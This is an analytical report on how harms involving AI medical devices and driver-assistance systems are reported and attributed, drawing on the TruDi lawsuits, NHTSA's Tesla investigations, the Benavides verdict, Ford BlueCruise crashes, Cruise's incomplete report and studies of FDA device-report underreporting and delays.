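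Even if problems per operation did rise, the AI might not be the cause. A release that adds an AI feature can also change the display, the instrument tracking, or how the software aligns a scan with the patient's head, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the AI. According to a post by Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Any navigation system has to track instruments, with or without that feature. The AI could still be responsible, because a correctly tracked instrument will look safe if the software has mislabeled the anatomy around it. To tell tracking errors from labeling errors, an investigator would need the recorded instrument positions, the labels on the screen and the software version for each operation.

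Two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued. Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Fernihough had a similar operation in May 2023. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right, it supports the claim that the display misled him, though it doesn't show which part of the system was wrong. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. It is hard to judge how alarming that would be without knowing what the 80% measured.

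The same surgeon performed both operations. He had also been a consultant to Acclarent, receiving more than $550,000 through 2024. His account of what he saw on the screen is important, but both sides will have reasons to question it. His attorney said he could not comment, citing patient privacy and the litigation. Reuters could not check the allegations because the records that might help are under protective orders.

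Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026. A ninefold rise in reports, with several similar accounts of misplaced instruments, is a good reason to investigate, but the public evidence so far does not establish that the AI injured anyone.

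### A heart monitor and a prenatal scan

The dispute over Medtronic's implantable heart monitors is about whether their AI screened out real events; nobody disputes that the monitors were in use. Medtronic accepts one missed event among the 16 reports alleging missed rhythms or pauses. According to Reuters, none of the 16 mentioned an injury. Medtronic warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify genuine abnormal rhythms, so a missed event could be an error the company expects rather than a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

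Attribution should be easier here than with TruDi. A cardiologist with the stored heart signal could check whether a pause occurred, and the device's log could show whether the AI had dismissed it. Medtronic blamed some incidents on a display fault. If the doctor never saw the alert, a display fault and an AI fault have the same effect on the patient, but they need different repairs.

The Sonio Detect report, by contrast, attributes the problem to the algorithm but describes no harm. An investigator could probably tell from the scan and the software's labels whether the algorithm was wrong, but MAUDE contains neither. Whether a wrong label could hurt someone depends on the sonographer, who can correct any error they notice.

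### How NHTSA sorted 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA had much better evidence in EA22-002, the investigation that led to Tesla's Autopilot recall. It examined 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency explains that it set about half of them aside. Its accompanying NHTSA analysis gives the numbers:

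| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept: front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Kept: car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Kept: driver's steering turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
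| Excluded: FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

About a quarter of the fatal crashes alleged to involve Autopilot turned out to be unrelated to it or to have happened without full Autopilot, compared with 8% of the nonfatal ones. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a death attracts speculation and the driver may not be alive to correct it.

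The automation may still have contributed to some of the crashes that NHTSA excluded. NHTSA was studying whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged, so it left out crashes with other causes. If a Tesla stopped for no reason and was then hit from behind, for example, the crash might well count as the other driver's fault. NHTSA also excluded 131 crashes because it had too little information about them. If all of them belonged with the crashes it kept, the share it kept would rise from 49% to 63%.

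The quality of the evidence also varied. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators worked from onboard video, event data recorders and data logs. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some. The share of undecided cases was slightly lower in the second group (13% against 15%), even though investigators had less evidence. They may have accepted Tesla's account in crashes that they would have found ambiguous if they had seen the video. NHTSA says the two groups led to similar conclusions.

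Among the frontal crashes in the detailed group, 109 had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA also examined what drivers did, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

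These figures show that many drivers weren't paying attention, but not that Autopilot was the reason. Drivers who brake in time mostly avoid crashing, so a sample of crashes in ordinary cars would also include many inattentive drivers. NHTSA had other evidence connecting the inattention with Autopilot's design. Tesla's monitoring system had registered the drivers as engaged. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off Autosteer when a driver steered anyway, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought that this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

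NHTSA concluded that weak driver monitoring combined with a capable system had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. The defect it identified was in the controls on the driver, but the crashes also required the automation to miss or mishandle something in the road, so blaming either one alone would leave out part of the cause.

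The investigation also showed that Tesla's own crash data were incomplete. A car can send data only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an air bag, seat belt tensioner or similar explosive device fires, and air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of from the car. Most of Tesla's competitors knew even less because they relied mainly on customers' claims. The agency therefore did not base its finding on a simple comparison of report counts.

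### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two main investigations of FSD, into different kinds of failure. The one about poor visibility began in October 2024 with four crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. By the time NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla built a function to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view and warn the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the function did not detect common conditions of this kind or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

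This is closer to a failure of the AI itself than the Autopilot crashes were. Tesla began work on an updated warning function the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. In a version of the rerun test, Tesla later estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, so it probably would not have affected the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks some went unreported as a result. When it upgraded the case, NHTSA listed six more recent incidents to analyze.

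NHTSA opened its investigation of traffic violations in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mainly describes cars entering intersections against a red light and cars moving into oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped correctly at the red light, then set off again while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software contributed, because different drivers are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake in the same place. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that intersection.

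In many Autopilot crashes, the driver had five seconds or more to notice the hazard. Here NHTSA is asking whether FSD's sudden maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning they happen too fast for even an attentive driver to stop them. If so, requiring drivers to supervise offers little protection, and it makes little sense to blame them for not intervening.

NHTSA depends on Tesla for much of the answer. To respond to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search may have missed incidents that customers described in other words. Most of the results were irrelevant, according to Tesla's request for more time, which NHTSA (2026) published. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and asked for another five weeks.

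Both investigations were open in July 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed either one or obtained a recall since.

### A jury divides the fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

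According to Claims Journal (2026), a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42.3 million, which implies a total of nearly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a judgment of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending.

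The lawsuit produced the kind of evidence that crash reports lack. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it sounded no alert and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert and recorded no reason. At 62 mph the car would cover about 150 feet in that time, and a driver looking for a phone on the floor would not have seen the alert.

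Electrek accuses Tesla of misleading the plaintiffs and the authorities to avoid handing over crash data. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the court should not have admitted the data-related evidence and that this evidence had prejudiced the jury. Tesla also objected to evidence about other accidents, which it considered too different to be relevant. Investigators like NHTSA's rely on comparing crashes to find patterns, but these comparisons can be unfair to the defendant in a trial about one crash.

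The jury's 33% is a judgment about responsibility, not a measurement of cause. Shares of fault have to add up to 100% in court, but a death can have several causes that were each necessary. The crash would almost certainly not have happened if McGee had kept his eyes on the road. It might also not have happened if the car had sounded an alarm when it detected the stop sign. If both are true, McGee's inattention and the missing alarm were each necessary for the death.

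### The manufacturers' argument

Tesla says that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argues that this overrode the car's safety features, so the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology", as it told NPR (*A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025). Tesla also argues that it had given drivers extensive warnings. McGee accepted responsibility for his actions.

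The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, gives the fullest version of the case. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that Florida law judges a product by the technology of the year it was made, and that these features were not customary in 2019. It also says the plaintiffs identified no car at the time that would have prevented the crash.

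More features can also create new dangers. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber thinks designers should weigh such trade-offs in advance, rather than a jury in hindsight. It also sees no point in a duty to warn people that searching for a phone while driving is dangerous, because everyone already knows this.

The broader argument is that if a manufacturer that adds one safety feature becomes liable for not adding others, its cheapest response is to add none. In *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, Tesla concedes that a safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" but says that it protects countless others and that such liability would lead to deaths. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive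 award in particular, because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and, in the foundation's view, Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The Chamber adds that the car complied with every industry standard and that the punitive award is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

Some of this is persuasive, since it would be unfair to judge a 2019 car by 2026 standards, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane does risk false alarms. The claim that McGee had overridden the system is weaker. The parties agreed that Autopilot stays engaged even with the accelerator pressed 20% of the way down, so a driver can override part of the system while the rest keeps steering. The Katy driver, who pressed the pedal to the floor, is a much clearer case of overriding the system.

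The incentive argument depends on whether features like Autopilot prevent more deaths than their misuse causes. If they do, discouraging them could lead to more deaths, as Tesla says. But no one can tell from a single crash whether they do, and NHTSA's findings suggest that a manufacturer could monitor drivers better rather than sell the feature as it was or drop it.

### When the human is supposed to catch the error

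A Level 2 driver is supposed to be supervising, so almost any crash that an attentive person could have avoided is by definition the driver's failure. NHTSA blamed the other vehicle in four of the fatal crashes it reviewed, so a Marquette University Law School faculty blog overstates its claim that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver. The claim is also of little use in determining the cause, because the rules put the blame on the driver before anyone has looked at how the system behaved.

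NHTSA has drawn different conclusions from similar driver behavior. After the first fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it found that the driver had been distracted for at least seven seconds, as Automotive Fleet reported. It closed that investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Closes Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot Crash* (2017). Seven years later, with hundreds of crashes to compare, it treated long periods of inattention as evidence that the design was inadequate. One driver who looks away for seven seconds may just be careless, but if many drivers do so while meeting the monitoring system's requirements, the system's design helps explain their inattention.

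When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2017, it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It used nearly the same words in 2026 when it closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas.

Investigators of medical injuries face the same difficulty with less data. A surgeon is responsible for knowing where an instrument is, so a punctured skull base can be recorded as a surgical error even if the surgeon was relying on a screen that showed the wrong position. When a radiologist agrees with software that has missed a tumor, the final mistake is the radiologist's. Once investigators attribute an injury to "user error", they tend to stop before asking why the user trusted the machine.

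Investigators can also compare designs. Similar drivers on similar roads should be inattentive about equally often with any system if inattention comes only from the drivers, but the rate should fall when the design changes if the design encourages it. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems by testing the cars and reading crash accounts, but it could not compare inattention rates because it lacked complete crash counts for any of the systems.

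## Unreported, late and bulk-filed reports

Measuring underreporting requires finding harmful events independently of the report database, for example by reading patients' medical records. The share of those events that also appear in the database is an estimate of the reporting fraction.

### How researchers measure the missing share

Suppose reviewers read the records of a random sample of patients and find 200 injuries involving some device, 10 of which are in the database. The estimated reporting fraction is 10/200, or 5%. If the database holds 60 reports of such injuries for all patients at the same hospitals over the same period, the true number of injuries is about 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200.

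This works only if reviewers are just as likely to find an unreported injury as a reported one. Usually they aren't, because a dramatic injury is more likely to leave a clear trace in the record and also more likely to be reported. Reported injuries then make up too large a share of those the reviewers find, which makes reporting look more complete than it is.

In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published the best-known estimate of underreporting in American hospitals. Reviewers looked for harm in the records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event. The systems had captured about 14%. Hospital staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable. They usually reported events like the remaining 25%, but had not reported these. CEPR, a Washington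 think tank, cites the 14% figure in a critique of the FDA but credits it to Congress's audit office.

The 14% covers every kind of harm, including infections and medication errors, but counts only reports made to the hospital's internal system, not to the FDA. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported to it than minor ones. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time. Congress created one in 1990, so the share may be higher today, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on the same scale.

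Researchers have studied underreporting far more for drugs. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that reporting systems typically missed 94% of adverse drug reactions.

Surveys suggest that many hospital staff who see an adverse event never report one. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. If the two groups of surveys are comparable, fewer than four in ten of those who had seen an event had ever reported one. However, results varied widely between surveys, and they can't be used to calculate the fraction of events reported, because a nurse who reported one event out of twenty counts as someone who reports.

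Many staff don't know where to send a report. In a survey at a Saudi hospital, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*, over 66% of intensive-care nurses had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could correctly name the national reporting system. Senior clinicians also seem to underreport. Most of the American physicians interviewed for *Factors influencing the reporting of adverse medical device events* implanted high-risk devices as part of their work and did not regularly report adverse events.

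Manufacturers filed over 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device adverse event reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). If a clinician tells neither the FDA nor the manufacturer about an event, there is usually nobody else to report it.

### Why no figure exists for AI devices

Nobody has measured a reporting fraction for AI-enabled devices, and the inspector general's method would be hard to apply to them. A patient's record shows a fall or an infection, but often doesn't show whether software helped to read a scan, which version was running, or what it displayed before the radiologist signed the report. Reviewers would first have to find the missed diagnosis, for example by having experts reread old scans, and then check the hospital's computer logs to see whether the AI had missed it too.

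Those cases would then be hard to match to MAUDE reports because of the missing locations and dates that Babic and colleagues found. A reviewer who found a missed tumor at a particular hospital in a particular month often could not tell whether any report was about that patient.

*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under product codes for stand-alone medical software, with and without AI, out of 5.1 million for all devices, or about one in 24,000. We can't tell from the count whether this software caused little harm, hospitals rarely used it in those years, or clinicians rarely suspected it of causing harm.

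The hospital figures are still a rough guide. If staff recognize and record only one in seven of the harms on their own wards, they are unlikely to do better with an error that leaves no visible injury for months. The reporting fraction for diagnostic AI seems more likely to be a few percent than 50%, but this is an inference from other products.

### Late device reports

A report can also reach the FDA long after the manufacturer learned of the event. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. They measured the time from the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report.

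Manufacturers filed 71% of reports within the 30-day deadline, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

The study identified 600,497 clearly late reports, not the more than 1.2 million given at the start of the journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The larger figure also counts 685,094 reports with unusable dates, many of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 84% were on time and 16% late, but two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

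| Event type | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Companies were more punctual in reporting deaths, but they still reported over a thousand late. The true number of late-reported deaths is probably higher because some deaths are filed under other event types, a problem MedTech Dive also mentions in its coverage of the study.

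Manufacturers were late more often with reports on riskier devices. They were late with 22.4% of dated reports on class III devices, the riskiest kind, and 6.9% of those on class I devices, the least risky. Recall classes run in the opposite direction, with class I the most serious.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025). Many of the devices with large numbers of late reports were infusion pumps and glucose monitors. BD, which makes infusion pumps, said its late reports came from a retrospective review of two million service records, which means it already had the information but had not recognized it as reportable. Reporting late is better than never reporting, but a company that never reviewed its old records would have appeared more punctual in this study.

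The study could not establish why reports were late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) offers as possible reasons that companies may knowingly withhold reports or may need time to verify what happened. The need to verify is a weak justification for a six-month delay, because the FDA asks only whether the device *may* have caused or contributed to the harm, and companies can add to a report later.

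Everhart and colleagues also had to rely on the manufacturers' own records of when they became aware of each event, so a company that writes down a later date will look more punctual. The reporting deadline is counted from that date, so an injury that took two years to reach the manufacturer and another 29 days to reach the FDA counts as on time.

When a company files reports late, the count is too low for the months in which the events happened and too high for the month in which the company files them. Analysts can correct this afterwards by sorting reports by event date, if the reports have one, but that is too late for anyone who was monitoring the count at the time.

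### Summary reports

For decades the FDA also let some manufacturers report many events at once in a quarterly spreadsheet instead of filing individual reports, under a program called alternative summary reporting. Agency records given to KFF Health News show that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The spreadsheets went into a database that only the FDA could search, so a surgeon who looked up a device in the public MAUDE database could see a handful of reports and have no way of knowing that thousands more existed.

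The FDA defended the program as an efficient way to review events. That is reasonable for a well-understood problem, since a reviewer learns little from the thousandth report of the same worn part, but outsiders couldn't check whether the problems were well understood. The agency revoked most of the exemptions in 2017 and ended the program in 2019. That June it released the old files, which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

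A public version had already replaced it. Medtech Insight's *MDR Reporting* traces the new program to an agreement on user fees, the payments companies make to fund the FDA's reviews, in which the agency promised the industry that it would accept more summaries. Medtech Insight's *Final Guidance Details FDA’s Summary Reporting Program* explains that manufacturers of many low-risk devices can report some malfunctions quarterly under the program. They must still report deaths and serious injuries individually.

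In October 2026 *The BMJ* published a study of how summary reporting has worked since then. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, the researchers found that companies had come to rely on it more, and that the FDA had continued it through exemptions that it never made public. Three of the results concern what the summaries contain:

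- 57% used the code for an adverse event "without identified device or use problem".
- 38% used the code for insufficient information about the device problem.
- 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

The first code can be accurate, since a patient may do badly even though the device worked and nobody misused it. But both codes are far less common among device reports in general. In openFDA's counts for May to September 2026, they make up about 7% of all uses of the 46 most frequent problem codes. This figure counts codes rather than reports, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

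Twelve thousand events is a small number beside the millions of reports in MAUDE, but it matters more to someone studying a single product, because one report may stand for hundreds of events. If a manufacturer files summaries for an AI device, a search that treats each report as one event will likewise count a summary of 50 malfunctions as one. No one has published how many reports on AI devices are summaries.

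### Two BlueCruise crashes

Vehicle manufacturers can't report crashes they never hear about, and two fatal crashes eight days apart show how easily that can happen. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways Ford has mapped. This account comes from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

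On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford traveling at about 75 mph hit the back of a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the navigation screen and glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The car's monitoring system still classed him as attentive, because a 0.2-second glance is enough to reset its timer.

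On March 3, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra and killed the drivers of both stopped cars. Again nobody braked, and the monitoring system classified the Ford's driver as attentive with high confidence. A cabin camera image shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, in front of her.

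In both cases the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly further by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date when Newsday reported on it. The NTSB also listed contributing causes in Ford's technology. The car in San Antonio could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and in Philadelphia BlueCruise let the driver go 27 mph over the speed limit.

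Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when the driver posted about it on a Mach-E owners' forum that Ford's staff monitor. Ford got the police report and filed with NHTSA the next day. Ford's filing was on time because the deadline runs from when a company receives notice.

Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called on April 4. The NTSB called because a state police officer had asked one of its investigators whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. Ford then reported the crash. If the officer hadn't asked and the San Antonio driver hadn't used that forum, the two crashes, which killed three people, might never have entered the database.

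Both cars sent data to Ford. In San Antonio, the car sent information about the trip until five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system started a 911 call two seconds after the crash, and Ford received data about it. But those data did not include whether BlueCruise was on, and the programs that did track BlueCruise did not transmit whether an air bag had opened. Ford had designed those programs to evaluate BlueCruise's performance, and no rule required it to use them to find crashes.

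The police could not have found out for themselves either, because reading the relevant data required Ford's help and a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new cars with Level 2 systems notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

### What Ford's reports suggest about the rest

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16. Data from the car were listed as the source of two, though in one of those the driver had reported the crash. For another 11, the database doesn't show how Ford learned of the crash.

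Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period and learned of 83% of those crashes from data the cars sent. The NTSB thinks the systems' performance alone can't explain a gap this wide, and concludes that companies probably underreport Level 2 crashes. More than half of new cars from nine other major manufacturers had the necessary equipment by the 2023 model year.

The NTSB's figures can be used to estimate how much of Tesla's 85% share of reports comes from its data connections. Without the crashes that came to light through the car's data, Tesla would have about 415 reports and all other manufacturers together about 325, which would lower Tesla's share to about 56%. Tesla's better data therefore seem to explain much of its share, but not all. The rest could reflect more cars, more use of the system or more crashes per mile. The estimate is rough because some of the excluded crashes would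 have surfaced in other ways.

Fatal crashes offer another rough check, since people notice them more reliably than mild ones. By The Verge's count, about 40 of Tesla's first 2,300 reported crashes were fatal, or 1.7%. Ford's 35 reports include three fatal crashes: the two described above and one involving an F-150 pickup. If Tesla's proportion held for Ford, three fatal crashes would correspond to about 172 reportable crashes, roughly five times as many as Ford reported. This suggests that Ford missed crashes but doesn't prove it. With only three fatal crashes, statistical uncertainty alone would allow anything from about 36 reportable crashes, almost exactly what Ford reported, to about 500. The pickup also may not belong in the count, since Ford later said the truck had no Level 2 system.

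### Late reports from Tesla

Better data connections don't guarantee prompt reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla after finding numerous crashes that the company had reported several months or more after they happened. The rules that applied to those crashes required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time. It told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delay and said it had fixed it.

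That may be true, and it resembles BD's account of finding old events in its service records. A fault in data collection is still serious when 83% of a company's reports depend on those data, because one software error can remove most of those reports at once. NHTSA set out to determine the extent of the delays, whether any crashes were still unreported and whether the late reports were complete.

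Tesla's batch, like a batch of late device reports, creates a false peak in any chart of reports by the month NHTSA received them.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software failed to recognize that she was under the car, so the robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

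Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and again ten days after the crash, but neither report mentioned the dragging. The dragging was the most important fact for a regulator because the software had caused it, while a human driver had caused the first impact. In November 2023, after the facts had come out, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

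A study of missing or late reports would not have caught this, because Cruise filed promptly and a count of crashes involving its vehicles would have been correct. The error was in the narrative, which NHTSA does not verify before publishing. It was discovered because the robotaxi had recorded video of the whole event and regulators saw it. Most crash reports are never checked against video in this way, so nobody knows how many others leave out something important.

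### Crashes that police never record

Police reports are the usual outside check on crash data, but they are incomplete too. In a 2023 study of the economic cost of crashes, NHTSA estimated that police had no report of about 60% of the crashes in 2019 that only damaged property, and of about 32% of those that caused injuries but no deaths. The estimates rest largely on a telephone survey about people's recent crashes and whether they had reported them to the police. Almost all fatal crashes get a police report.

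For every 100 injury crashes the police know about, there are about 47 more they don't. For every 100 property-damage crashes they know about, there are 150 more. The crashes they miss are mostly mild, and few would have met the Standing General Order's criteria for Level 2 systems.

Robotaxi operators must report some collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves without calling the police. A robotaxi company's count can therefore include many crashes of a type mostly missing from police data on human drivers. Comparing the two without correcting for this makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

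### Errors in the other direction

Databases also contain too many reports of some events. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that from 2008 to 2017 the FDA received reports of over 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths with a suspected link to a medical device. Those totals leave out unreported harm, but they also include duplicates and some patients who would have died anyway.

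Some duplicates are easy to remove because they share a report number. *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of metal plates for broken wrists, merged follow-ups with the original report this way. This method misses duplicates when a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer each report the same injury, since their reports have different numbers. Finding those requires comparing dates, devices and narratives, which is difficult for AI devices because of gaps in the reports.

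Unrelated deaths, like those of the two Dario users, are harder to remove because nobody can determine the cause from a short narrative. The crash data also include some unrelated deaths, partly because of the 30-second window.

Stimulated reporting can produce a much larger error. In June 2021 Philips recalled breathing machines, used mainly by people with sleep apnea, because the foam that muffled their noise could break down and users could inhale the particles. The recall eventually covered over 15 million machines, according to MedTech Dive. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam, and none described an injury or a death. From then until the end of September 2023, the agency received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of death.

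Reports rose from about three a year to nearly 50,000 because millions of people learned that their machine might have harmed them. Many of them had cancer, lung disease or headaches for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the foam. The foam can't have become that much more dangerous in the month of the announcement, and use of the machines was falling as owners stopped using them or sent them back.

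The earlier count of 30 reports was too low to measure harm reliably because, as MedTech Dive notes, Philips had held back reports before the recall. The surge came partly from the delayed discovery of real problems and partly from publicity, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

Litigation can have the same effect. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 about Essure, a sterilization implant that had been available since 2002. By then thousands of women were suing its manufacturer, Bayer, which announced during those months that it would stop selling the implant in the United States. Many of the reported injuries may have been real, but that year's report count doesn't measure how often they happened.

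When reports about a product increase, the event dates can help show why. The new reports should mostly describe recent events if the product has recently become more dangerous, but many should describe events from years earlier if publicity prompted people to come forward. Researchers could apply this test to the TruDi navigation system, especially to reports filed after Reuters' February 2026 article, which may have prompted some of them. The test won't work for the many reports on AI devices that have no event date.

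Publicity has little effect on crash reports that start with data from the car. News coverage doesn't change whether an air bag opens, so publicity can't have produced much of the rise in Tesla's count. But a manufacturer that relies on drivers to call, as Ford mostly does, could receive many more reports after a well-publicized crash even if its cars behave no differently.

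## AI harms outside the device and crash reporting rules

Companies had to file most of the missing reports described so far, or would have had to if they had known about the harm. For many other AI products that can hurt people, companies have no such duty. A program that suggests drugs to a doctor, a watch that estimates blood pressure, an AI note-taker in a consulting room and a chatbot that answers health questions could each contribute to a death without anyone having to tell the FDA.

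### Where the FDA draws the line

The duty to report applies only if the product is legally a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software from the definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists them: software for running a health facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying data, along with some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment.

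Clinical decision support is exempt if it meets all four conditions explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, single lab results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
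- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

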